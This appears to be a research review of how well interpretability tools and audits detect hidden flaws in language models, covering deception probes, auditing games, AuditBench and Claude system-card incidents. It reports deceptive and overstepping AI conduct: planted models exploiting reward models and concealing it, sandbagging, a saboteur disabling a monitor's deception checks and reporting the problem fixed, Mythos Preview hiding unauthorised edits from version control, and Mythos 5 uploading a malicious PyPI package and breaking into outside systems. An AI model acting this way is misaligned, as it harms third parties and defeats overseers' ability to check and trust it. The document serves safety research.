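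In a second experiment, the researchers ignored the labels and compared overall patterns of feature activity. The patterns separated responses in which a model carried out an insider trade from those in which it refused. But these responses differed in much more than honesty. The most informative features included ones for securities regulation and for quantities in structured data, so a detector that used them might respond to trading rather than deceit.

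### Probes for deception and their limits

Ordinary probes have produced much stronger results. In 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained linear probes to distinguish honest answers from strategically deceptive ones. *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) reports that the probes reached AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.999. They caught 95–99% of deceptive answers at a false-alarm rate of 1%. The miss rate on these tests was therefore 1–5%, far below the 20% that one commenter guessed for the monitor in Grosse's sketch.

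A false-alarm rate of 1% is good for research but would be hard to manage in a deployed monitor. In the earlier example of ten million sessions, a tenth of that rate gave reviewers almost 1,700 hours of work. Seth and Sankarapu also note that running the probes requires access to a model's activations, which independent auditors don't have under current regulations.

The low miss rate also applies only to the kinds of deception tested. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) examined whether eight earlier probes, including Goldowsky-Dill's, could recognise falsehoods that models tell while playing a character. Three models gave 8,916 answers to factual questions, both as ordinary assistants and as characters such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician.

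In the simplest comparison, every false answer follows instructions to play a character and every true answer follows ordinary instructions, so a probe could score perfectly just by recognising the instructions. The researchers therefore also compared true and false answers that followed the same character instructions. Many of the probes failed in this comparison, more so than in the simple one.

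To find out what the probes were detecting, the team built three sets of examples in which truth conflicted with something that usually accompanies it:

- *Obedience.* The model has to add 7 and 6 and put the answer in square brackets. The true answer is in round brackets and the false one is in square brackets, so a probe that tracks obedience prefers the false answer.
- *Likelihood.* Earlier examples in the prompt reward false answers, which makes the model more likely to give another one. A probe that tracks how likely an answer is will then prefer the false one.
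- *The character's belief.* The model plays someone who privately believes something false but has no instructions to say so. A probe that tracks the character's belief will treat the falsehood as true.

All eight probes failed at least one of these tests. The researchers then trained a new linear probe on simple facts, including answers that conflicted with instructions. It passed all three tests and had the best overall results, which suggests that better training examples can make even a simple probe more reliable. But because the researchers designed it after learning what misled the others, its success is weaker evidence about sources of confusion that nobody has thought of.

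Their definition of a lie is also debatable. They count as a lie any statement that contradicts what the model says as an ordinary assistant, even if the user asked it to play a flat-earther, and they accept that this isn't clearly deception. A developer might reasonably want a monitor to ignore open role-play. But a model can drift into a character without being asked, and a probe that tracks the character's beliefs could then classify the character's falsehoods as honest. Von Klinski and colleagues also cite work by Kretschmar and colleagues (2026) in which Goldowsky-Dill's probes failed to generalise in some cases. Any detector may also fail once training, or the model itself, optimises against it.

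### Amodei and Nanda on how reliable inspection can become

A month after DeepMind published its negative results, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, took a much more hopeful view in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025). He argued that developers need an "MRI for AI", a scan with a high probability of finding problems such as tendencies to deceive people or seek power. He considered a model's behaviour poor evidence of whether it is deceitful, and compared relying on it to asking people whether they are terrorists.

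Amodei would "bet strongly" on interpretability reaching this point within 5–10 years, and said Anthropic aimed to detect most model problems reliably by 2027. Amodei's main evidence was recent progress in tracing circuits and in finding flaws that researchers had planted in models. Amodei also acknowledged that Anthropic had found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, while even a small model might have a billion concepts or more. The known share would then be about 3%, or closer to 1% without the dead features.

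Neel Nanda, who co-wrote both the DeepMind comparison and the study of 113 tasks, responded in the 2025 essay on deceptive AI mentioned earlier. Nanda had once believed that interpretability was a realistic route to highly reliable safeguards, but now thought its supporters were applying a double standard. Nanda agreed that a deceptive model could fake its behaviour, but thought they overlooked similarly serious problems with inspecting its internals. Superposition and errors in the tools would prevent very confident conclusions even if the model did not try to hide anything.

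Nanda suggested that "highly reliable" might mean a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe. He expected that, without a breakthrough, neither inspection nor behavioural tests would reach that level for AI systems far more intelligent than people. He had limited confidence in this view, partly because large numbers of AI researchers might change what is possible.

The two positions are more compatible than they seem, because a scan could meet Amodei's goal of detecting most problems without giving a developer enough evidence to rely on a clean result alone. A scan that found 90% of problems would meet that goal, but its 10% miss rate would be a hundred times what a 99.9% standard allows.

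Nanda also argued that finding signs of misalignment is informative, while failing to find them is much less so. Suppose a developer thinks a model has a 5% chance of being flawed, and tests it with a detector that catches 40% of flawed models and wrongly flags 1% of sound ones. An alarm raises that chance to about 68%, but a clean result lowers it only to 3.1%. An alarm also gives the developer something to investigate, such as the text that set it off, whereas a clean result gives no obvious place to look for what the detector missed.

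Nanda therefore wants developers to use inspection alongside other imperfect safeguards, because its errors may differ from theirs. Suppose inspection and behavioural tests each miss 20% of flawed models. If their misses are unrelated, only 4% of flawed models pass both, but if they miss the same models, 20% still do. Researchers would have to try both methods on the same flawed models to find out which case is closer to the truth.

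## Blind audits of models with planted hidden objectives

In a *blind audit*, or auditing game, one group plants a flaw in a model and another looks for it without knowing what it is. Researchers can use these audits to try inspection and behavioural tests on the same flawed models. In the best-known example, *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks and colleagues at Anthropic, March 2025), three of four teams found the hidden objective. Researchers have since repeated the game with AI agents in place of people and run similar audits on dozens of other models. In these larger tests, tools that examine a model's internals have helped less often than tools that only prompt it.

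### How Anthropic planted the objective

The audited model was a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku trained to exploit its *reward model*, a separate network that scores a language model's answers during training to teach it to give answers that score well. If the reward model makes systematic mistakes, a language model that has learned to exploit them can get high scores for worse answers.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes the two stages of training. In the first, the model read invented documents about a research paper, supposedly from the University of Oxford, that listed 52 preferences shared by all reward models. Some were harmless, such as a liking for recipes with chocolate, but others were dangerous, such as a dislike of advice to see a doctor. In the second stage, the model learned to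 act on 47 of these preferences and to hide that it was doing so.

The chocolate was only a symptom of the objective the auditors were looking for, which was to do whatever the model believed reward models would score highly. Asking the model was little use. In a baseline test for *Split Personality Training* (2026), an open copy of the model, built on Llama 3.3 70B, admitted to exploiting its reward model 0% of the time.

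### What the features contributed

Seth and Sankarapu report that the teams with interpretability tools did much better than a team without access to the training data. This comparison doesn't show how much the tools helped, because access to the data alone might explain the difference. The data contained the invented documents, so an auditor who searched it for "reward model" could read a description of the flaw.

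Automated auditors make it easier to separate the contributions of interpretability tools and data search, since researchers can run the same agent many times with different tools. In July 2025, *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* introduced an agent that could talk to the target model, search its training data and read sparse autoencoder features. A single agent found the planted objective 13% of the time, and pooling the findings of many agents run in parallel raised this to 42%. The Anthropic team found that interpretability tools and data search were both key to success, but it had also used this audit to develop the agent, so the rates may not hold for other models.

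Some of the features' value came from giving the agents indirect access to the training data. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that these agents could win with a dictionary trained on the target's own data, including the invented documents, but failed with one trained on text without those documents. The dictionary may have been little more than a complicated way to search for incriminating text. That would be a serious limitation, because an objective that arose by accident might have no documents describing it.

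Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then tried a new tool, the *natural language autoencoder*. One copy of the target model, $V$, learns to describe an activation $h$ in a few short paragraphs. A second copy, $R$, learns to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training makes the following error small:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - R(V(h)) \rVert_2^2$$

This is the same squared error that a sparse autoencoder minimises, but with written text instead of a list of features. The team trained one of these tools and, for comparison, a new sparse autoencoder on general text without the invented documents.

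Agents with the natural language autoencoder could identify the root cause without access to the training data. In a typical success, the agent got the target to add chocolate to a recipe, and the autoencoder's description of the target's activations labeled this a known reward-model bias. The sparse autoencoder didn't reliably help, whether or not the agent also had the training data. It had a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for reward-model bias.

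This is good evidence that a tool for examining a model's internals can uncover a planted objective that the auditor hasn't read about, but the team had help that inspectors of a new model would lack. It trained the tool at a layer where earlier research had located a feature for reward-model bias. Descriptions from tools trained at a later layer mentioned individual biases but not reward models. The descriptions also often make false claims about the text the model is processing, so an auditor has to confirm anything important by other means.

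Agents that could search all the training data did worse than agents that could search only the first-stage data, because those with all the data expected the flaw to come from the later stages and mostly searched there. Agents with only the first-stage data often found the Oxford documents almost immediately, and the new tool did not help them further.

### What one game can measure

A blind audit comes closer to measuring an inspection's miss rate than other tests on model organisms do, because the auditors can't adjust their methods to suit the answer. It also tests the whole process. If an audit fails because a busy auditor ignored a probe, that counts as a miss, but the probe's score on labelled examples wouldn't reflect it.

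However, four teams working on one model can only show how often auditors succeed on that model. The sample contains only one flawed model, and by the formula used for Grosse's sketch, catching one model organism is consistent with a miss rate of up to 95%. Running an agent on the same model a thousand times would not lower that figure.

The auditors also knew there was something to find, which gave them a reason to keep looking even if they found nothing for several hours. An inspector who thinks a new model is probably fine has a reason to stop. A game in which every model is flawed also can't measure false alarms, because an auditor who always reports a problem will always be right.

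In one respect, the game is harder than a real inspection, because the auditors had to name the objective, whereas a developer could hold back a model that behaved oddly even if nobody could explain why. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' tool mostly helped agents connect a behaviour they had already seen to its cause. It did not significantly increase the number of odd behaviours they discovered. A developer who only needed to know that something was wrong would therefore have gained less from the tool than its success in the game suggests.

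### AuditBench and its 56 models

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) enlarged the sample to 56 models, all built on Llama 3.3 70B. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user, inventing citations about AI safety or quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. For each behaviour, the team trained some models on example conversations and others on documents that describe the behaviour.

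Sheshadri and colleagues then trained the models not to confess, again in two ways. The milder method only showed the model good examples of keeping the secret, while the stronger one also penalised confessions. Before this training, models that had learned from documents confessed on about 51% of test prompts, and those that had learned from conversations confessed on about 9%. After the stronger training, the rates were about 2% and 1%.

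The auditor was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a fairly small model. It could always hold ordinary conversations with the target model, and in most set-ups it had one extra tool. It investigated each target 16 times in each of 13 set-ups, for 896 audits per set-up. At the end of each audit, the agent listed ten guesses, and it succeeded if any described the planted behaviour.

The most successful tools did not use the target's internals. *Text completion* has the target continue raw text outside the usual chat format. *User sampling* has it write the user's next message instead of its own reply. *Prefilling* forces its reply to begin with chosen words. In the *scaffolded* versions, a second language model writes 20 or 100 varied prompts at a time and returns all of the target's answers to the agent.

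| Tool added to ordinary conversation | Uses internals | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Scaffolded text completion | No | 58.0% |
| Scaffolded user sampling | No | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | No | 51.6% |
| None | No | 35.5% |
| Summaries from Petri, an automated tester | No | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | Yes | 22.3% |

The value of internal tools depended on how the team had trained the target model. The five tools included sparse autoencoders, steering and *activation oracles*, which are language models trained to answer questions about activations. For models trained on documents with the milder secrecy training, the tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. For models trained on conversations with the same secrecy training, they made almost no difference. For models with the stronger secrecy training, agents did 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points worse with the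 tools than with conversation alone. These models are presumably closer to the ones a safety case must address.

AuditBench also gives some evidence on whether internal and conversational methods miss the same flaws. On one version of a model that was sceptical about AI regulation, the agent found the scepticism in 1 of 16 audits by conversation alone, 8 with a sparse autoencoder, 14 with an activation oracle, and 15 with scaffolded prefilling, a conversational tool. Another model gave only positive feedback to people who said they worked at Anthropic. None of the internal tools helped the agent find this, but scaffolded user sampling exposed it in 15 of 16 audits, because the target wrote messages from users who claimed to be Anthropic staff. In these two cases, which the team picked as illustrations, the internal tools found nothing that a good conversational tool missed. Nanda's argument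 for combining methods depends on there being other cases where internal tools find flaws that conversational tools miss.

### Good evidence that agents failed to use

Sheshadri and colleagues also checked each tool's output without the agent and found that some tools produced useful evidence that didn't lead to more successful audits. They call this the *tool-to-agent gap*. It has several causes, not all of which involve internals.

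The agent never tried plain text completion in two thirds of the audits that offered it. The scaffolded version probably did so much better because it generated the varied prompts for the agent.

Other tools misled agents. Models steered towards honesty often confessed to misconduct they had not been trained to commit, and agents spent their time investigating it. A developer who took such confessions at face value would also be misled, because an increase in confessions after steering is not evidence that they are true.

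Relevant evidence wasn't always enough for agents to find the hidden objective. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that worked only for the test cases. The sparse autoencoder showed a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but agents asked general questions about puzzles and code and didn't test for this kind of cheating. Even if the feature's label was accurate, an auditor still had to think of the right hypothesis, so a more complete dictionary or more reliable features wouldn't prevent this kind of miss.

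A stronger agent might make better use of the same tools, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect the choice of scaffold to matter less as agents improve. The results are therefore a poor guide to the best that internal tools could achieve. They are more useful for predicting how a particular auditor would do with particular tools, which a developer would have to report in a safety case.

If a developer counted every failure to name the behaviour as a clean result, the best tool would have a miss rate of 42%. Under the earlier assumptions of a 5% chance of a flaw and a 10% false-alarm rate, a clean result would lower the chance of a flaw to about 2.4%. Agents did worst on models trained on conversations and given the stronger secrecy training, succeeding in only 22.2% of audits on average across the tools. For these models, a clean result would lower the chance of a flaw only to about 4.4%, a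 reduction too small to be of much use.

The false-alarm rate in that calculation is still an assumption, because every AuditBench model has a planted behaviour. The agent always makes ten guesses, so it would report ten problems even in a model that had none.

### Audits that included sound models

Two blind audits mixed flawed models with benign ones. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) reports the results of one, which the UK AI Security Institute ran with partners including Anthropic. A red team trained five models, two of which deliberately underperformed in certain tests. It also gave some of the models distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives, to provoke false alarms.

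The blue team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and apply deception probes. It classified only one of the five models correctly, missing one of the two sandbaggers and flagging all three benign models. The probes correctly flagged one sandbagger and did better than the conversation-based methods, but the distracting habits also set them off, and the team struggled to tell when to trust them.

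In a second phase, the blue team could also train the models, but it classified only two of the five correctly, still worse than chance. Training a model on a single correct answer to a test question restored the full performance of both sandbaggers. It sometimes improved the benign models too, so it worked better for removing sandbagging than for detecting it. A developer who only wanted to know what a model could do might not need to know whether it had been sandbagging.

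Anthropic had a much better result in January 2026. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of an internal Claude model to sabotage work at Anthropic and compared them with two benign versions. An automated agent tested all five in conversation and simulated tasks, and a researcher then had two hours to review the results. The researcher identified all five correctly, putting the probability that a model was a saboteur above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for each benign model.

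The saboteurs had no training in avoiding detection, and some of their sabotage was blatant. When one had to repair a crashing safety monitor, it switched off the monitor's checks for deception and reported the problem fixed. Even so, the automated agent's summaries and average scores exposed only one of the three. The agent had flagged incriminating transcripts from the other two, but these were hard to find among thousands of others, many of which showed milder misbehaviour. The researcher found them by reading the transcripts with the most worrying scores.

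Neither audit gives a usable error rate. Catching all three saboteurs is consistent with a miss rate of up to 63%, and flagging neither of the two benign models is consistent with a false-alarm rate of up to 78%. The British team's three false alarms out of three suggest a false-alarm rate of at least 37%, but a red team had designed those models to look suspicious. Taylor and colleagues say that ten models, including those from a practice game, and a single blue team are too few for statistical guarantees. Neither audit measures how often auditors would wrongly flag an ordinary new model.

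### Whether planted flaws resemble natural ones

All these rates come from flaws that researchers installed on purpose, usually with a short burst of training on one topic at the end. There is good evidence that this can make a flaw unusually easy to see from the inside. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, examined 33 model organisms built on seven models. They ran each organism and the model it came from on 10,000 passages of unrelated text and averaged the difference in activations at each of the first five positions:

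$$\bar{\delta}_j = \text{average over passages of } \left(h_j^{\text{after}} - h_j^{\text{before}}\right)$$

This average often revealed the subject of the extra training, though it should have revealed little if the training had affected only the planted behaviour. For a model with false beliefs about baking cakes, the average translated into words such as "culinary", and adding it to the model's activations made the model turn unrelated requests into recipes. Agents with this information were more than twice as good at identifying the general purpose of the training as agents that could only chat with the models, and over 30 times better at identifying specific details.

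The trace probably arose because every training example shared a topic, so the model learned to represent that topic weakly all the time. Mixing unrelated text into the training mostly removed the trace, although it sometimes also weakened the planted behaviour. A flaw that arose gradually from varied training might leave no such trace. An inspection method tested only on models with planted flaws and strong traces could therefore miss few flaws in testing but many natural ones.

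Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, tested how much the training method affects how easily tools can find a planted habit. They planted three harmless habits, such as bringing up submarines in military conversations, in two small models with about a billion weights each. They used seven training methods and adjusted the training so that models with the same habit showed it about equally often. Any difference in how easily a tool found the habit was therefore unlikely to arise because one model showed it more often.

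The training method made a large difference to how easily a habit could be read from a model's internals. The most realistic method, which altered some of the examples in one model's original training instead of adding more training afterwards, often produced habits that were harder to read. Habits that models learned by imitating another model's answers were generally much harder still. Otherwise, no training method was consistently easiest to inspect across habits, tools and models. Sparse autoencoders gave so little valid signal that the team left them out of its main results.

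These findings suggest that audits of planted flaws make internal tools look better than they are, but there is also evidence that such audits can make the tools look worse. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, found that the training used to plant a flaw can damage a model in ways that make the flaw harder to read. They examined 80 small models that other researchers had trained to follow a hidden rule when making a decision, such as whether to buy a car. The models had become worse at conversation, and their written reasoning looked much less natural than the original model's.

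Wang and colleagues retrained the models with a gentler method and then tested the *logit lens*, a simple tool that translates a model's intermediate activations into words. The tool tended to improve most on the models whose general abilities had recovered most. Among 19 of the organisms from the submarine study and its companions, it also worked better on models that had kept more of their general knowledge, with a correlation of 0.76. This doesn't prove that the damage hid the flaws, since the training method could have affected both the models' abilities and how well the logit lens worked. Either way, an organism that can barely hold a conversation is a doubtful stand-in for a commercial model.

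A developer therefore can't correct a miss rate measured on planted flaws by adding a fixed safety margin, because the rate could be too high or too low, and the size of the error depends on how the flaws were planted. Testing models whose flaws were planted by many different methods would help. If a tool found flaws planted by only some of the methods, the developer would know that its success depended on the method, but not which method, if any, comes closest to ordinary training.

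Measuring how often an inspection misses natural flaws would require a set of flaws found by other means. A set built from its own findings would leave out every flaw the inspection missed. Released models could supply a few suitable cases if developers checked whether the inspection before release had found the flaws that users later discovered.

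## Inspections of Claude models before release in 2025 and 2026

Anthropic has published what it found inside several Claude models before releasing them. These findings appear in *system cards*, documents in which a developer describes how it tested a new model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the company's first to report using tools that examine a model's internals. Anthropic later learned that some Claude models had broken into outside companies' systems during tests. Comparing the published findings with these break-ins gives an early indication of whether inspecting a model before release finds the flaws that matter.

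Some of the findings explain misbehaviour that Anthropic had already seen. Others reveal new problems or support a claim that a model has no hidden problems. A safety case most needs support for that claim, but the cards contain very little of it. The Sonnet 4.5 card comes closest to providing it.

### Ruling out one explanation for Sonnet 4.5's good behaviour

Sonnet 4.5 did much better than earlier Claude models in tests for misbehaviour, but it was also very good at noticing that it was being tested. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out in *Claude Sonnet 4.5* that this could explain much of the improvement without the model being any safer. Inspectors can check this explanation by using a steering experiment, like the one in Grosse's sketch, to see whether the model behaves worse when it can't recognise tests.

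Anthropic compared Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal representations at different stages of training and found that the model's recognition of test scenarios "grew more salient during training". According to Transformer's news report *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested*, features linked to this recognition were active when the model read a series of emails designed to tempt it into blackmail. The researchers then suppressed these features with steering, which in its simplest form subtracts a multiple of a feature's direction from each activation.

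They tried this in *honeypots*, which are scenarios that tempt a model to misbehave, and in longer simulated conversations. The model mentioned much less often that it was being tested, and in some cases it misbehaved more. But it behaved at least as well as earlier Claude models.

Any change to a model's activations might make it misbehave, so the experiment also needs a comparison with an unrelated direction. In a made-up example, an older model attempts blackmail in 20% of runs and the new one in 1%. Suppressing the new model's recognition of tests raises its rate to 6%, but subtracting an unrelated direction of the same size instead raises it to 5%. Then only one of the five extra percentage points is due to the model no longer recognising the test. Even if all five were, recognising tests would account for only about a quarter of the 19-point improvement.

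This calculation assumes that the suppression worked completely. A drop in stated awareness doesn't show that it did, because Anthropic found that recognising a test influenced some of the model's behaviour even when its output didn't mention being tested. The model might also have recognised tests through a feature that the researchers didn't suppress.

Mowshowitz had a separate reason to doubt that recognising tests explained the model's improvement. The model also improved on some tests with so little context that the identical situation could easily have come up in real use, so it couldn't have known it was being tested. He still thought that recognising tests had at least some effect in many places.

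Together, these results are fairly good evidence that Sonnet 4.5 was not behaving well only because it recognised that it was being tested, but they are not evidence that it had no other hidden flaw. For example, a flaw triggered only by a certain phrase would not appear in tests without that phrase, even if the model's recognition of tests were suppressed. The experiment rules out or limits one cause of misbehaviour that researchers had already thought of, and they would need a new experiment for each other cause.

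The effect of suppression also varies between models. Anthropic steered another Claude model with dictionary features and with directions it found by contrasting pairs of prompts. This again reduced the model's remarks about being tested but had little effect on how often it misbehaved.

### How often later models treated audits as tests

Later cards contain more measurements of how often models recognise tests. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5's internal representations seemed largely able to distinguish tests from real use, with "only modest behavioral effects" so far.

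Anthropic's *System Card* (April 2026) for Claude Mythos Preview distinguishes what the model wrote from what it seemed to represent privately. The card estimates that the model privately represented that it might be in a test in about 29% of behavioural test transcripts. The red-teaming project Failure-First cites 7.6% of audit turns. The two figures are compatible because a transcript has many turns and counts if any one of them does.

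Remarks in the model's written reasoning would have been a poor substitute for these measurements. Mythos Preview commented about 30% more often on being tested than Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model, did. But according to *Evaluation Awareness*, a set of notes on the card, Anthropic attributed the increase mainly to Mythos Preview refusing more often and wording its refusals differently.

The most recent figures are for Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes them as one underlying model with different safeguards. Before the model's release in November, an investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each audit transcript, and a judge scored the results from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the internal readings connect the model's awareness of a test "to a concrete choice or action the model takes". 43% of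 Mythos 5.2's transcripts scored at least 6, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. The 29% for Mythos Preview isn't comparable because it counted transcripts where the model merely considered that it might be in a test.

The figures come from *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), which criticises the card for giving little or no estimate of how this awareness changes the model's behaviour. Even the direction of the effect is not obvious, because a model that thinks it is being tested might behave better to impress the testers, or worse because it thinks nobody real can get hurt.

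An outside experiment suggests that the new model behaves better. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) put models in a honeypot where they could cheat on a task, and in some runs added a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark. With the line, Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. The result is tentative because it comes from a few days' work and one environment, and because the model was told about the benchmark instead of having to recognise the test for itself.

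How much could this distort an audit? Suppose a model misbehaves at rate $p$ when it takes a situation as real and at rate $q$ when awareness of a test shapes its choices, which happens in 43% of transcripts. The audit then measures

$$m = 0.57\,p + 0.43\,q.$$

Since $q$ can't be negative, $p$ is at most $m/0.57$, or about 1.75 times the measured rate. If awareness reduces misbehaviour as much as it reduced cheating in peralice's experiment, $p$ is about 1.5 times the measured rate. In that case, if an audit found misbehaviour in 2% of transcripts, the rate in real use would be about 3%.

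However, the calculation assumes that awareness is spread evenly over the scenarios. In Mythos Preview, clear cases of stated awareness appeared mainly in a few kinds of scenario, including the most extreme ones, where auditors presumably also look for the worst behaviour. If a model recognises every blackmail scenario as a test, the audit gives no upper limit on how often it would attempt blackmail in real use. The readings may also miss some awareness, a limitation that Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists under the heading "Evaluation awareness may be more prevalent than we believe". Repeating the suppression experiment on each type of scenario would be the most direct way to find out how much awareness matters.

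### Explaining rule-breaking that Anthropic had already seen

In a few cases during internal testing (fewer than 0.001% of interactions), early versions of Mythos Preview broke a rule and then tried to hide it. One found a way to edit files it had no permission to change, and altered the version-control system so that the edits wouldn't appear in the change history. Features for concealment, strategic manipulation and avoiding suspicion were active during the relevant reasoning.

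Anthropic also used an *activation verbalizer*, which is similar to the describing half of the natural language autoencoder. *White-Box Interpretability*, from the same set of notes, describes it as an earlier version of Mythos Preview that learned to summarise single activations in words. It helped in a case where the model used macros (reusable blocks of code) against its instructions. The model had set a variable called "No_macro_used" to true at the top of its script, but nothing else in the script used it. The model's written reasoning didn't mention any intention to deceive, but the verbalizer described a "trick to obscure intent from code-checking heuristics".

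The script alone was ambiguous, because the variable could have been a careless leftover. The verbalizer's description makes concealment a more likely explanation, and there was no other record of the model's intention at that moment. But the verbalizer's descriptions may contain false details, so Anthropic gave more weight to concepts that appeared in them consistently at several positions in the text.

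This precaution helps less if the mistakes are related. Suppose the verbalizer wrongly mentions deceit at 10% of positions. If its mistakes were independent, the chance of five wrong mentions in a row would be one in 100,000. If one misleading phrase in the transcript affected all five positions, the chance could be close to 10%. Neighbouring activations contain much of the same information, so the true figure is probably in between.

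The dictionary, by contrast, can't add a concept that isn't in its list, but the list may lack the concept that matters. The dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet, for example, lacked some London boroughs.

Steering gave stronger evidence about causes. Anthropic found directions for emotions by comparing the model's activations on stories about characters with different feelings. Steering towards positive emotions increased destructive actions, and steering towards negative ones reduced them. This is surprising because few inspectors would have put positive emotions on a watch list of dangerous features.

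For Claude Mythos 5, released in June, Anthropic again used internal evidence to interpret behaviour it had already discovered from the model's actions. The model still sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals, and the analyses indicated that it was aware these actions were "transgressive" while it took them. If this is right, the model already knows which actions are forbidden, so teaching it this won't be enough.

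### Finding new problems in training transcripts

Anthropic also used features to look for problems it hadn't yet noticed. According to *Section 4b*, another page of the notes, an automated system regularly sampled transcripts from the later stages of Mythos Preview's training. It looked for features representing deception, distress, awareness of tests and *reward hacking* (exploiting flaws in how training scores answers).

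The analyses showed that the model sometimes reasoned about how a grader would score its work without saying so. *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* (Yalvaçer) reports at least one case of deliberate concealment. This is the clearest example in the cards of internal evidence revealing something that a reader of the model's written reasoning alone would have missed.

The system flagged transcripts above the 99th percentile, a threshold that is useful for finding misbehaviour but not for showing that a model is safe. If the threshold is set from one feature's readings in a million transcripts, the system flags about 10,000 of them whether or not the model is honest. Reviewers can expect to find the worst cases near the top of the ranking. But the number of flagged transcripts doesn't measure how much misbehaviour there is, and transcripts below the threshold may still contain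 some.

### What internal evidence added to the 2026 incidents

All four incidents Anthropic assessed in September 2026 happened in security exercises in which a Claude model had to break into a target machine and find a secret piece of information. The instructions said the model had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the internet. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public site from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen outside systems installed the package, and the model used a password leaked by one of them to get into a security company's database.

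Anthropic found the incidents by searching transcripts for signs of internet access, without using internal evidence. Such evidence might help to show whether Mythos 5 really believed it was in a simulation, as it kept writing. In July, Anthropic had largely accepted the model's claim. In September, the company concluded that the model's reasoning was biased towards conclusions that allowed it to continue the task.

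Most of the evidence for this came from behaviour. Separate copies of Mythos 5, shown each piece of output from the incident in isolation, judged 79% of the pieces to come from real systems. The original model had clearly judged only about 1% to be real. Researchers also replayed parts of the transcript with stronger hints that the internet was real. The model more often acknowledged that it might be, but continued about as often as before. It gave up its original route to uploading the package only when told unambiguously that the site was on the public internet.

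The internal evidence supports the same conclusion, but more weakly. The *T-lens* measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation that comes before a given word. When the model wrote that its environment was simulated, the T-lens detected words such as "probably" and "perhaps" at 11.6% of positions, compared with 8.2% in a matched control. Natural language autoencoders also gave a "this is real" signal in 44 of the 234 actions (19%) where the model explicitly called the environment simulated.

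There are at least two innocent explanations for the 44 signals. One description said that a "real Stripe Checkout page" had loaded, which could mean only that the payment page worked. The tool's descriptions are written by a copy of the model, which may also have added this judgement itself, as copies of Mythos 5 usually did when they saw the output out of context. Running the tool on an exercise that really was simulated would help to settle this. If "real" appeared in 19% of those actions too, the signal would mean very little.

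The researchers also paused the transcript and asked the model whether it might be doing harm. In 2,430 answers, the model said that its actions were harmless and its environment simulated. Of these, 103 (4%) showed a stable signal of rationalisation, meaning that at least three of five descriptions mentioned it at some length. Anthropic noted that a phrase like "building a justification for continuing" may just describe the text, because the model was writing an argument that it was in a simulation.

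A second incident involved an unreleased research model. When asked whether it would continue if it knew its target was real, the model said no in 225 of 300 answers, but in 210 of those it continued with the task anyway. The rationalisation signal appeared in ten of those 210 answers. As a check, the researchers looked at answers in which the model accepted that its targets were real and stopped, and found no reliable signal. This is the right comparison, but the model stopped in only 15 of the 225 answers. If the signal were equally common in those 15, there would still be a 48% chance of seeing none, so the comparison is informative only if it included many more answers.

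Anthropic called the results from Mythos 5's internals "weakly suggestive" and inconclusive on their own, which seems right. It said that researchers have more experience interpreting a model's written reasoning and its answers to questions than the output of tools that examine its internals, so in practice it trusts the reasoning and answers more. It relied on these, along with replays, for the other two incidents. Claude Opus 4.7 had written openly that its target was a real website, so there was no similar doubt about what it believed.

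Internal evidence might still be useful where a model's written reasoning is misleading. One of Anthropic's new monitors, which reads a model's reasoning after the fact, missed the Mythos 5 incident because it classified the environment as simulated based on that reasoning. A monitor based on activations wouldn't depend on the written reasoning in the same way. Before relying on one, Anthropic would need to know how often it raises false alarms in ordinary exercises.

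### Why the audits before release gave no warning

The system cards had described milder forms of the same behaviour, and the Mythos 5 card had reported that the model knew when its actions were transgressive. But Anthropic's audits before release "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present".

Better features would probably not have closed this gap. Anthropic had never tested its models on a security exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and could not be solved within the permitted targets. It has since built one, and Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs. At that rate, a few ordinary behavioural tests would have exposed the flaw. Internal readings also depend on the situation, because a feature for rationalising an attack can't be active before the situation gives the model one to rationalise.

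Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, took severely harmful actions in about 30% of runs, and only after stating that the environment was simulated. Because it was simulated, Anthropic is cautious about what this implies for real use. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists the contents of the card for Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which include a test of whether the model will publish harmful content to public package registries. This test covers the failure that Anthropic now knows about, but the company thinks its tests probably have other gaps.

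## The weight developers' safety arguments give to internal evidence

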